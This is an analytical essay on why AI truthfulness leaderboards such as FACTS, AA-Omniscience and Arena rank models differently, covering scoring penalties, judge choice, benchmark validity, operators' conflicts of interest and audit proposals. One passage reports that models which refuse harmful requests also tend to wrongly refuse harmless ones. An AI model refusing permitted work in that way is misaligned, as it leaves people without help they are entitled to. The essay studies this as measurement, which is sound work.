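The penalty for wrong answers is the most likely cause of the first conflict. When only correct answers count, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus finish in that order on both FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience, the two tests of answering from memory. Subtracting wrong answers on AA-Omniscience moves Claude from last of the four to second.

But the same subtraction on FACTS Parametric leaves Claude last by almost 30 points. The penalty changes Claude's position on AA-Omniscience because Claude was only 3 points behind GPT-5 on correct answers there, compared with 23 on FACTS Parametric. Each model was about as cautious on one test as on the other. Claude gave no answer to 30% of FACTS Parametric questions and a partial answer or none to about 33% of AA-Omniscience questions. The figures for GPT-5 are 13% and about 12%.

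So the penalty explains the reversal only in combination with the difference in questions. Google's questions came from popular searches with answers in Wikipedia, while AA-Omniscience covers professional subjects. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A test with more law questions would therefore have suited Claude better than one with more health questions.

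A penalty for wrong answers changes the order most when models have similar accuracy. The fifteen models on FACTS Parametric range in accuracy from 16% to 76%, and ranking them by correct minus wrong answers gives nearly the same order as ranking them by correct answers (ρ = 0.85). The main exception is GPT-5 mini, which abstained on two thirds of the questions and would rise from fourteenth to seventh.

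GPT-5.1's results are harder to explain. It beat GPT-5 by more than 10 points on the Omniscience Index but scored 12 points lower on FACTS, including 15 points lower on the search test. One possible reason is that the two leaderboards used different settings. Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5 separately at high and minimal reasoning effort, while Cheng and colleagues give one result per model without stating the effort. Running both tests at the same setting would show whether the difference in settings matters.

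### Knowing more and inventing less

Different questions about the same ability can change a ranking, but so can testing a different ability. The four FACTS tests make a useful comparison because one company ran them all on the same fifteen models. The rank correlations between them, calculated from the published scores, are:

| Pair of FACTS tests | ρ |
|---|---|
| Parametric and Multimodal | 0.54 |
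| Grounding and Multimodal | 0.54 |
| Grounding and Parametric | 0.28 |
| Parametric and Search | 0.23 |
| Grounding and Search | 0.04 |
| Multimodal and Search | −0.10 |

With fifteen models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, so four of these six are indistinguishable from zero. A model's rank at using a search engine barely predicted its rank at keeping its answers to what a document says.

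Scores agree much more closely when the ability, scoring rule and grader all stay the same. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991. The comparison with FACTS isn't quite fair, because the 86 models include weak ones, which are easy to tell from strong ones, while the fifteen on FACTS were all fairly strong. Even so, the choice of models is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

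The difference in abilities also helps explain how Gemini could improve on one leaderboard and get worse on another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Parametric and 20 higher on Search, but 5 lower on Grounding. It answered more questions correctly from memory and with search, but was more likely to add something that the document didn't support. Arena checks every factual claim in an ordinary conversation, so it should also catch unsupported additions, and the 2.5 series still ranked there as the most factual of the Gemini models.

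FACTS Multimodal, which scores contradictions separately, further supports this explanation. The four models that most often avoided contradictions were all OpenAI's, at 62% to 65% of replies, compared with 43% to 51% for the Claude models. These scores fit Arena's results for the two companies, but not for xAI. Grok 4 avoided contradictions in only 32% of replies, yet Arena called the July 2025 version "a solidly factual model". Grok 4 may simply be worse with images. Arena's fact-checkers could settle this by grading the same replies that FACTS scored, so that only the method differs.

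Arena found only a weak positive correlation between human preference and factuality, so we should expect most of the models that voters liked best to fall as factuality counts for more, as they did. If the correlation were 0.3, a model two standard deviations above average on preference would on average be only 0.6 above on factuality. Its combined score would fall as factuality's weight increased, even though it was more factual than most models. Claude's falling line therefore shows that people like it more than its accuracy alone would justify, which is compatible with a good result on AA-Omniscience. Arena's direct statement that OpenAI's newest models are more factual does conflict with that result.

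### Judges and chance

Different judges probably don't explain why FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience rank models differently. Both used a Gemini 2.5 model to compare short answers with reference answers, and Artificial Analysis chose its grader because it agreed with human grading more closely than GPT-5 and two other models did. Judges are a more likely cause on tests of long replies, where they make more mistakes. Researchers could check by saving the replies and having each leaderboard's judge grade the other's. If the ranking changes, the judges are responsible, because everything else is the same.

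Chance can also reorder models that are close together. On the Omniscience Index, a question is worth 1, 0 or −1, so with a share c of correct answers and i of wrong ones, the standard error on n questions is

√[((c + i) − (c − i)²) / n]

For Claude 4.1 Opus on 6,000 questions, this gives a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points, so its 15-point lead over GPT-5 is far too large to be luck. But GPT-5.1 scored between Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4, which were less than 5 points apart. GPT-5.1 was therefore within 2.4 points of at least one of them, and a different set of questions could have reversed the order of that pair. A different set could also have reversed the order of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 48 and 46 on the 3,000 questions of version 1.1.

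Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that the index had a standard deviation of at most about half a point. That rules out random variation in the models' replies as an important cause, but the repeated runs don't measure how much the index depends on which questions the test included. Rankings by topic are much less certain. The original test averaged 143 questions on each of its 42 topics, so a model that gets 40% of a topic's questions right has a margin of error of about ±8 points.

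### Evidence from 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of what makes benchmarks agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the typical model, and four on which the answer format had distorted the rankings, leaving 48. They grouped these by the concept each was supposed to measure and calculated how closely the rankings matched within and between groups.

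If the names were accurate, tests of the same concept should agree with one another more than with other tests. But leaving out summarisation, two tests of the same capability agreed no more closely, on average, than two tests of different capabilities, and a strong model did well on nearly all of them. Safety tests with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities.

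Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual questions. Like Land and Bikel, they estimated a model's chance of success from its ability and the question's difficulty, once with a single ability for two benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then tested how well each version predicted results they had held back. For knowledge and reasoning tests, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, the improvement was 0.062.

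Rankings on the two kinds of refusal test had an average correlation of −0.42, because models that refuse dangerous requests also tend to refuse innocent ones. The tests measure different failures, and avoiding one often leads to the other, so the disagreement doesn't mean that one of the tests is invalid. Similarly, a model that guesses more often can score better on accuracy but worse on hallucination rate.

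How a test is built can affect model rankings more than what it tests. Rankings for racial bias and gender bias on the same benchmark were much more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks, and the correlations differed by 0.72 on average. When Desai and colleagues divided scoring formats into three types, a shared format also predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

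Separating only the model-judged tests from all the others produced a larger gap (0.526 against −0.058), but the judges may not be the cause. Only refusal tests used a model judge in that analysis, and all but one of them did. Model judges could make rankings more alike, or the gap could arise because refusal differs from reasoning and comprehension. The one refusal test without a model judge, a multiple-choice test called SGBench-mcq, produced rankings similar to those of other multiple-choice tests, which suggests that format affects rankings. But the question-by-question analysis suggested that it measured something different from two of the reasoning tests whose rankings it resembled, so this one benchmark can't support a general conclusion about model judges.

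Truthfulness was not one of the study's concepts, so applying its findings to truthfulness leaderboards is an inference. The appendix lists TruthfulQA under "knowledge", alongside medical exams and MMLU. WikiFact, another factual test, was among those dropped because of their format. The two summarisation tests counted overlapping words and did not check whether the article supported the summary. The judges in the study mostly decided whether a model had refused a request, which is very different from deciding whether a claim is true. To test the inference directly, researchers would need several factuality tests and several grounding tests, each scored both by a model judge and in some other way.

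### TruthfulQA and general ability

Two tests can also agree because both reward generally capable models. Desai and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* (Ren and co-authors, 2024), which found that rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow a general capability score. This casts doubt on developers' use of tests such as TruthfulQA to show that their models were becoming more truthful. If scores rise whenever models become more capable, a higher score doesn't show progress on truthfulness in particular.

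The newer data suggest that this applies to TruthfulQA. Using a separate ability for each of the four knowledge tests in the question-by-question analysis, including TruthfulQA, improved predictions by only 0.002 on average. What TruthfulQA measures, at least in its multiple-choice version, is hard to distinguish from what a medical exam measures. Kearns found a similar pattern in a large set of results from another leaderboard, where the main factor behind the scores was little more than model size.

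To find out whether two tests share anything beyond general ability, researchers can calculate a partial correlation. If tests x and y have a correlation r with each other, and correlations a and b with a measure of general ability, then

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Suppose two truthfulness tests each correlate at 0.8 with general ability and at 0.64 with each other. The correlation between the tests is fairly high, but it falls to zero after adjusting for general ability, because 0.64 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their main analysis didn't make this kind of adjustment.

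Scores that penalise wrong answers seem to depend less on general ability. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on their overall Intelligence Index but badly on the Omniscience Index, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. A penalty may therefore be the best way to make a factuality test measure something that other benchmarks don't. Leaderboards with a penalty will also tend to disagree with those without one, even if both work as intended.

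### The same score with different mistakes

Overall scores can also hide disagreement about individual questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as shuffling the options. Different prompts produced similar scores but different answers, which the paper calls "prompt multiplicity".

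On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point or less between prompts. Yet the same model typically gave different answers to more than half of the questions depending on the prompt. On a question about a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease, Llama3-8B chose different drugs when the options were reordered. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, always chose tetracycline, which is risky in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would just mark both models wrong.

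If a model is wrong because it is uncertain, asking it the same question several times would reveal the uncertainty. A model with a consistent misconception would repeat its mistake, so a user would have to check the answer against an outside source. Ganesh and colleagues found that errors on TruthfulQA were mostly consistent misconceptions, while those on Med-HALT mostly came from uncertainty, although models got only about 25% to 30% of the questions right on both. They also found that methods for detecting hallucinations mainly detect inconsistency, so they are likely to miss consistent misconceptions.

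Prompt wording probably doesn't explain why AA-Omniscience and FACTS rank models differently. If a new prompt turns 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones, the model's score and rank stay the same. Instructions that encourage or discourage guessing are different because they change how many questions a model attempts. Wording could also matter more in rankings based on a few dozen questions, where gains and losses are less likely to cancel out.

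A right answer that depends on the order of the options is of little use to a user. Ganesh and colleagues counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen prompts produced the same answer at least 80% of the time. By that standard, models were consistently right on only about 15% to 20% of questions. A leaderboard that counted only consistent answers could rank models differently from one that used a single prompt. The study used mostly older open models and gave them no chance to abstain, so newer models may well be more consistent.

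### When a single ranking is defensible

Leaderboards may rank the same models differently because some of the tests are invalid, or because "truthfulness" covers several abilities that don't always go together. Desai and colleagues point out that a low correlation between leaderboards fits both explanations. Researchers can tell them apart by checking whether tests of the same narrow ability agree.

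For short answers from memory, the evidence favours the second reading. Two companies wrote their questions independently, and the four models we can compare came out in the same order on accuracy. The four FACTS tests also measure different abilities. A person can be good at general knowledge and careless at summarising, so low correlations between those tests are not a reason for suspicion.

There is much less evidence on grounding. Vectara and FACTS Grounding both check replies against a document, so they should rank models similarly. At launch, Vectara's hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro (the share of its summaries that failed) was 13.6%, about four times the leader's, while FACTS placed the same model fourth of fifteen. One model isn't enough to establish a conflict, and FACTS also fails replies that don't address the request. If the same fifteen models took both tests and the rankings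 were still nearly uncorrelated after allowing for that rule, the first reading would be hard to avoid, and at least one test would need repair.

An overall ranking can be meaningful even if truthfulness is several things. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another, as Desai and colleagues note. The total is useful because each sign helps doctors decide whether the baby needs help. A truthfulness ranking also needs to inform a particular decision, such as which model to choose for a law firm that mostly summarises contracts.

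An overall ranking with no stated purpose reliably orders two models only when one is better at everything. The fifteen models on FACTS form 105 pairs. In 30 of them, one model scores higher on all four tests, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. The order of the other 75 depends on how much each test counts.

Gemini 3 Pro's first place holds up well by this standard. It beat eleven of the other fourteen models on every test, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were ahead of it only on Grounding, by less than a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on Grounding and, very slightly, on Multimodal. If the other three tests count equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro would take first place only if Grounding made up more than about 67% of the total, as it might for the law firm. The order in the middle of the table is much more fragile. With equal weights, OpenAI's o3 was 0.7 points ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus,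 but raising Grounding from 25% to 30% of the total puts Claude ahead.

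## Who is independent enough to check the leaderboards

Google chose to count the four FACTS tests equally, which put o3 ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus. Google had no obvious reason to prefer either of those models, but it makes Gemini, which came first. Anyone who runs a leaderboard makes many such choices, and most operators sell AI products or earn money from companies that do.

### Six parts of independence

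An organisation can be independent in some ways and not in others. Its independence depends on who owns it and who pays for it, but also on who chooses the questions, who keeps the private ones, who chooses the judge and who can hold back a result. The table compares four of the leaderboards on these points, along with a newer project by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises a test that outsiders can audit, with results published in full.

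| | FACTS | Vectara | Artificial Analysis | Arena | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Google | Private company | Private company | Private company with venture investors | Charity |
| Funding | Google | Sales of AI software | Advice, data and custom tests for companies | Paid tests for AI developers and other companies | Donors, foundations and technology companies |
| Choice of questions | Google | Vectara | Artificial Analysis, using GPT-5 | Arena's users | Full Fact |
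| Custody of private questions | Kaggle, which Google owns | Vectara | Artificial Analysis | No fixed set | The 22 graded so far are public |
| Choice of judge | Google | Vectara, which uses its own | Artificial Analysis | Arena, alongside its voters | Full Fact, which uses its own staff |
| Power to publish | Google | Vectara | Artificial Analysis | Arena | Full Fact |

The last row is the same for all five because no outsider can make any of these organisations publish a result it would rather withhold.

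FACTS is formally the least independent of the five. Cheng and colleagues say that Kaggle conducts every evaluation, which at least keeps the Gemini team from choosing favourable settings for its own models. But Kaggle is also listed among the paper's author affiliations, so the people who keep the private questions work alongside the people who wrote them. There is no evidence that Gemini's developers have seen those questions. If they had, comparing scores on the public and private questions wouldn't reveal it, because a model trained on both would do equally well on each.

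Vectara has a different conflict of interest. It sells a hallucination detector, and a leaderboard on which every model hallucinates helps advertise that product. Vectara therefore has a reason to prefer hard articles and a strict judge, and to be slow to admit that the judge is poor, but no reason to favour Google over OpenAI.

Artificial Analysis calls itself an independent benchmarking company and says it sells advice, data services and custom benchmarking. Its customers include AI companies that want private tests, according to Summify's summary of its business. Artificial Analysis therefore has no model of its own to promote, but some of the companies it ranks may be paying it.

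### Arena's customers and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Arena, then called LMArena, launched its first paid service in September 2025, which lets companies have Arena's users test their models. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. All four also have models in the public ranking. Annualised revenue had reached $30 million by December 2025, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, and $100 million by the end of June 2026, according to *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises* by the research firm Sacra. Sacra infers that most of the early money came from a few large contracts. If so, Arena has more to lose from annoying one customer than a business with thousands of small customers does.

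Arena also has a strong reason to be fair. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that customers have to trust the public leaderboard, so a scandal there would damage the paid service too. That is a good reason to doubt that Arena would engage in crude favouritism, such as selling a higher rank, but it is less reassuring about advantages that readers can't easily see.

Singh, Nan and colleagues described advantages of this kind in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Researchers at Cohere, which sells its own models, led the work together with several universities. They found that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena also showed some companies' models to users far more often than others'. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the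 data from Arena's contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

Testing many versions can raise a score in two ways. The first is luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 8 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about two standard errors, or 16 points, above its true rating. New votes gradually remove this advantage. If the published score includes the early votes and three times as many new ones, about 4 of the 16 points remain.

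The second way is to learn what Arena's voters like. Fresh votes don't correct for this, because the new voters like the same things. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Arena and roughly doubled its win rate on a test built from Arena's prompts. An AI model judged that test, so the gain may be a different size with human voters, but some gain seems likely.

Arena denied that its practices were unfair. It said that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that if one company chose to run more tests than another, that didn't mean Arena had treated the second unfairly. It had publicly described its pre-release testing since March 2024. It rejected the proposal to publish the scores of unreleased versions because nobody else could try those models, but it was more open to showing models to users at more equal rates.

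The reply is weakest on disclosure. Readers benefit from knowing that a published score was the best of 27 even if they can't try the unreleased models, just as readers of a drug trial benefit from knowing how many earlier trials failed. The open invitation also does little for a small developer that can't afford to build 27 versions. Arena has a stronger case when it says that a model tuned to please its voters does please them, since votes measure exactly that. But votes still make up 75% of the result in its factuality ranking, so a developer that has learned the voters' tastes can rise there without making its model more accurate.

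Arena has since made such testing a larger part of its business. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* says that laboratories need feedback on how to improve their models, and Sacra counts more than 300 pre-release tests. Paying for feedback from the people who will later vote on the model is legitimate product research, but companies that don't pay get less of that feedback.

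Arena has also found and corrected a bias that helped particular companies. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through, and noticed that a model had an advantage if the same company had made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes how Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for this advantage and for a preference for the answer on the left. Outsiders would have struggled to find either bias without Arena's records. An operator with conflicts of interest can still be the best placed to find a fault, but readers then depend on its willingness to look.

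### When a company loses its own test

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test on which its own models didn't come first. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks, and under the strictest score a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt but were fully consistent on an average of only 85.8% of the families. According to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% and another OpenAI model came second. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third.

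This counts against the suspicion that companies only publish tests they win, as does Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on OpenAI's SimpleQA in Google's later comparison. Gemini 3 Pro's first place on FACTS is easier to believe because the model also came first on AA-Omniscience, which Google didn't make.

A company's test can favor its own model even if that model loses. Suppose the company's choice of questions gives its model an undeserved 3 points, but a rival's model is really 5 points better. The rival still wins by 2 points. A more useful check is whether the company's models do better on its own tests than their results elsewhere would predict.

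The design of Humanity's First Exam could even have hurt Google. Kelly and colleagues kept a draft question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. If each model independently failed 10% of the drafts, 41% would survive. At least one Google model would have failed 46% of those, and the OpenAI model only 24%. Newer models probably share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, so this filter may have made the test somewhat harder for Google and Anthropic than for OpenAI. In practice the failures are surely not independent, and the effect may be small. Still, because the filter could have worked against Google, the winner's name is poor evidence about bias in either direction.

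The release is better evidence about the power to publish than about truthfulness tests. Google published an unflattering result, but 73% of the remaining wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which have little to do with knowing facts.

### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact, a charity that normally checks claims by politicians and the press, turned its attention to chatbots after a trial in which several repeated misinformation about fake images and other false claims. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that the chatbots did this both before and after it had published its own articles on the claims.

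Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first report from a larger project. For ten weeks its fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day. For this report they graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

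- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the model recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
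- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. The chatbots also named their sources inconsistently. In a few cases the answers changed materially, and one model no longer gave a coherent answer.

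Most leaderboards would miss day-to-day changes. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on a random 2% of days, a single test has a 2% chance of catching it, while seventy daily tests have a 76% chance. Full Fact also published the questions, its own answers and the analysis, so anyone who thinks an answer is wrong can say which one and why. The drawback is that developers can now train on all 22 questions.

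Repeating the questions does much less to improve the test's estimate of accuracy in general. Each chatbot answers 22 questions 70 times each, which makes 1,540 answers, but a model that gets the rule on voter ID right today will usually get it right tomorrow. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula for the effective number of judges, those 1,540 answers carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. Even if Full Fact knew exactly how well a chatbot handled each of the 22 questions, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 17 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, which is far too wide to rank the leading models.

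The questions are also British. This helps a reader in Cardiff who wants to know whether a chatbot can tell Welsh rules from English ones, but the results are of little use for judging the answers an Indian or American user would get.

Two of the criteria require more judgement than the rest. Whether an answer about asylum support is balanced depends partly on which considerations the reader thinks are important, and two careful fact-checkers could disagree. Full Fact wrote the questions, decided the right answers and graded the responses, so it had as much control over its test as Google has over FACTS. Another fact-checking organisation could regrade a sample without seeing the first grades, and the two organisations could publish their level of agreement (kappa) for each criterion.

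Full Fact's funding also presents conflicts of interest. Full Fact's *Funding* lists a total income of £3,054,478 for 2025. Meta and its British subsidiary paid about £407,000 of that, and Google and a fund it supports paid about £360,000. The two companies, which both make AI models, thus supplied about a quarter of the charity's income. A separate £400,000 grant from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation covers the benchmark's first year, according to Tobitt's *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (2026).

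Google has since stopped funding Full Fact. In announcing this in October 2025, the charity suggested that the perceived need to please the US administration had influenced Google's decision (Full Fact, 2025). It cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. Its head of public affairs told Tobitt that it hopes Google will fund it again, so it might be tempted to treat Gemini gently, or harshly out of resentment. Nothing suggests that it has done either, and it says that funders have no say over its content. Readers can look for signs of either bias because the charity lists its funders and publishes its questions.

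### Proposals for better checks

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, has called for more independent benchmarks and more public testing. Several other proposals are more specific and would catch different faults.

According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there is wide support for letting independent auditors examine AI companies' systems. He was talking about the safety of the companies' products, but auditors could examine leaderboards too. To check an answer key, an auditor would draw a random sample of questions, including private ones, and look up the answers. If the auditor found no errors in 300 questions, they could be 95% confident that the key's error rate was below 1%.

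Auditing a judge for favouritism takes more work. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 10% of model A's false answers and 20% of model B's. An auditor needs about 200 false answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Since around 30% of the models' answers are false, people would have to grade more than 600 answers from each. Grading that many is practical for two models but not for eighty.

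Auditors also need funding. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists OpenAI as the funder of a 2026 audit of the data in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose development OpenAI had also funded. Epoch AI also lists xAI and Anthropic among its past funders. Publishing such a list is good practice, but an audit would be more convincing if every ranked company paid into a common fund and none could choose the auditor.

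**Item-level results.** In *Science* in 2023, Burnell and colleagues urged researchers to publish the result for every question, not just the average. Outsiders could then apply their own penalty for wrong answers and look for models that repeat the errors in an answer key. They could also compare models more precisely. Suppose two models score 81% and 79% on the same 1,000 questions. From the totals alone, the margin of error on the gap is about ±3.5 points, so the lead might be luck. If the question-by-question results show that only the first model was right on 60 questions and only the second on 40, the margin shrinks to just under ±2.0 points, and the lead is barely statistically significant.

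Operators that keep their questions private could release the grades under code numbers and withhold the text. This would be enough for the calculation above, but not for checking whether the answers are right. Arena already publishes some of its data, though its users' conversations raise a privacy problem that a fixed set of questions doesn't.

**Shared custody.** *Benchmarking Is Broken*, a 2025 position paper, proposes sealed tests, a question bank that the community regularly renews, and delayed publication. One could also divide the private questions among several holders and rotate them. If Google, a university and a standards body each wrote and kept a third of a test, anyone could compare a model's scores on the three parts. If a Gemini model led its rivals by 8 points on Google's questions but by 3 on the others, the 5-point difference would be suspicious. None of the five organisations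 in the table divides its questions this way. Doing so would catch access to private questions that a comparison of public and private scores misses, but each extra holder could also leak them.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is running a three-week competition with $50,000 in prizes alongside the exam. The competition rewards people who find tasks that models fail, which will produce harder tests but won't reveal faulty ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, did have a bounty for errors in 2025. Later that year, FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The bounty evidently missed many errors, perhaps because few people can judge such questions.

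A bounty also attracts people with an interest in the result. A developer gains by reporting questions on which its model was unfairly marked wrong and by keeping quiet about wrong reference answers that its model matched. Organisers could reduce this bias by paying reviewers to examine a random sample of questions as well.

In a checklist, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to define what they are measuring and justify how they measure it. Such documentation can expose a misleading denominator, though not a false answer or a secret conflict of interest. Arena's log has an example from its ranking of AI agents. One score measured how quickly a model recovered after a command failed, so it covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, and a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. In October 2026 Arena began counting failures per command and explained the change. AA-Omniscience's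 hallucination rate has a similar denominator, since it covers only the questions a model didn't get right.

**Government measurement bodies.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face-recognition software. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen. This keeps developers further from the questions, the scoring and the publication of results than any of the five organisations in the table does. In early 2026 NIST also issued draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models.

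NIST's method for testing face recognition would be hard to copy exactly, because the leading laboratories don't hand over their models. NIST would have to send its questions to their servers, where the companies could record them. A government is also less neutral about facts than about face recognition, because it has an interest in what a chatbot says about unemployment, a war or the last election. A government body that marks such answers needs protection from interference by ministers.

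### What counts as evidence for federal buyers

The US government already requires the language models it buys to be "truth-seeking". President Trump set this requirement in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order also requires them to be ideologically neutral.

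That December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies what to ask of sellers. The basic list is an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluation results. The seller supplies all of this. The guidance sets no minimum score for factuality and doesn't require an independent test.

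A seller can therefore meet the basic requirements without any outsider checking whether its model's answers are true. It may well quote leaderboard scores in its documents, and Google could quote its scores on FACTS. An agency that wanted better evidence could write 200 questions from its own work, have its staff agree on the answers, and test every bidder's model under the same conditions. A benefits office would learn more from this test than from a model's score on trivia questions, such as those about *The Rockford Files*.

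### Who checks the checkers

All these proposals face an old philosophical objection. If Full Fact checks the chatbots, someone should check Full Fact, and someone else should check that checker. The chain either never ends, loops back on itself, or stops at someone everyone has to take on trust. According to the objection, nobody has really validated the leaderboard in any of these cases.

Scientists faced the same problem with thermometers, because checking one seemed to require a better one. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied their construction. He could therefore reject mercury as a standard without knowing the true temperature. The agreement gave him a good reason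 to prefer air thermometers, although they might all have shared an error.

Several imperfect checks can together support a leaderboard, even if none is authoritative, as long as they have different weaknesses. Suppose an audit of the answer key misses 30% of serious faults, a comparison with another leaderboard misses 40%, and a test with planted errors misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of serious faults escape all three checks (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5).

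The weak point, as with panels of judges, is whether the checks are independent. Suppose 10% of faults are invisible to every check, perhaps because all of them rely on the same mistaken Wikipedia article. With the same individual miss rates, about 13% of faults now escape all three checks. Adding more checks of the same kind can never bring that below 10%.

Recent outside studies of chatbots show the value of such agreement. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers to questions that American voters commonly ask. Both that study and Full Fact's much smaller British one found chatbots giving out-of-date information about civic matters. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) used professional journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, and found that AI assistants routinely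 misrepresent the news in every language tested.

These organisations may share a bias, however. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and a charity that has raised money to look for errors would find it awkward to report none. Their agreement that chatbots make mistakes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Their interests don't explain why the British and American studies found the same fault, but their similar questions might, because both asked about rules and candidates that change often, where any out-of-date model would make mistakes.

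When a ranking survives a check by a rival with the skill and motive to overturn it, that is stronger evidence for the ranking than another check by an ally. Google had good reason to find fault with OpenAI's SimpleQA and removed many of its questions, but the top five models kept their order. This evidence would be weaker if both companies had made the same mistake, which is possible because both relied heavily on Wikipedia.

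Checking can also end with a fact that anyone can look up. A reader who doubts Full Fact's answer on voter ID can read the law, and one who doubts which county that Arkansas farm is in can find the court's decision. Neither has to trust another leaderboard validator, though both have to trust the public record, which is occasionally wrong. But no document settles whether a chatbot's answer about asylum support is balanced. The best check available is a second and third opinion from people with different politics, who may still disagree.
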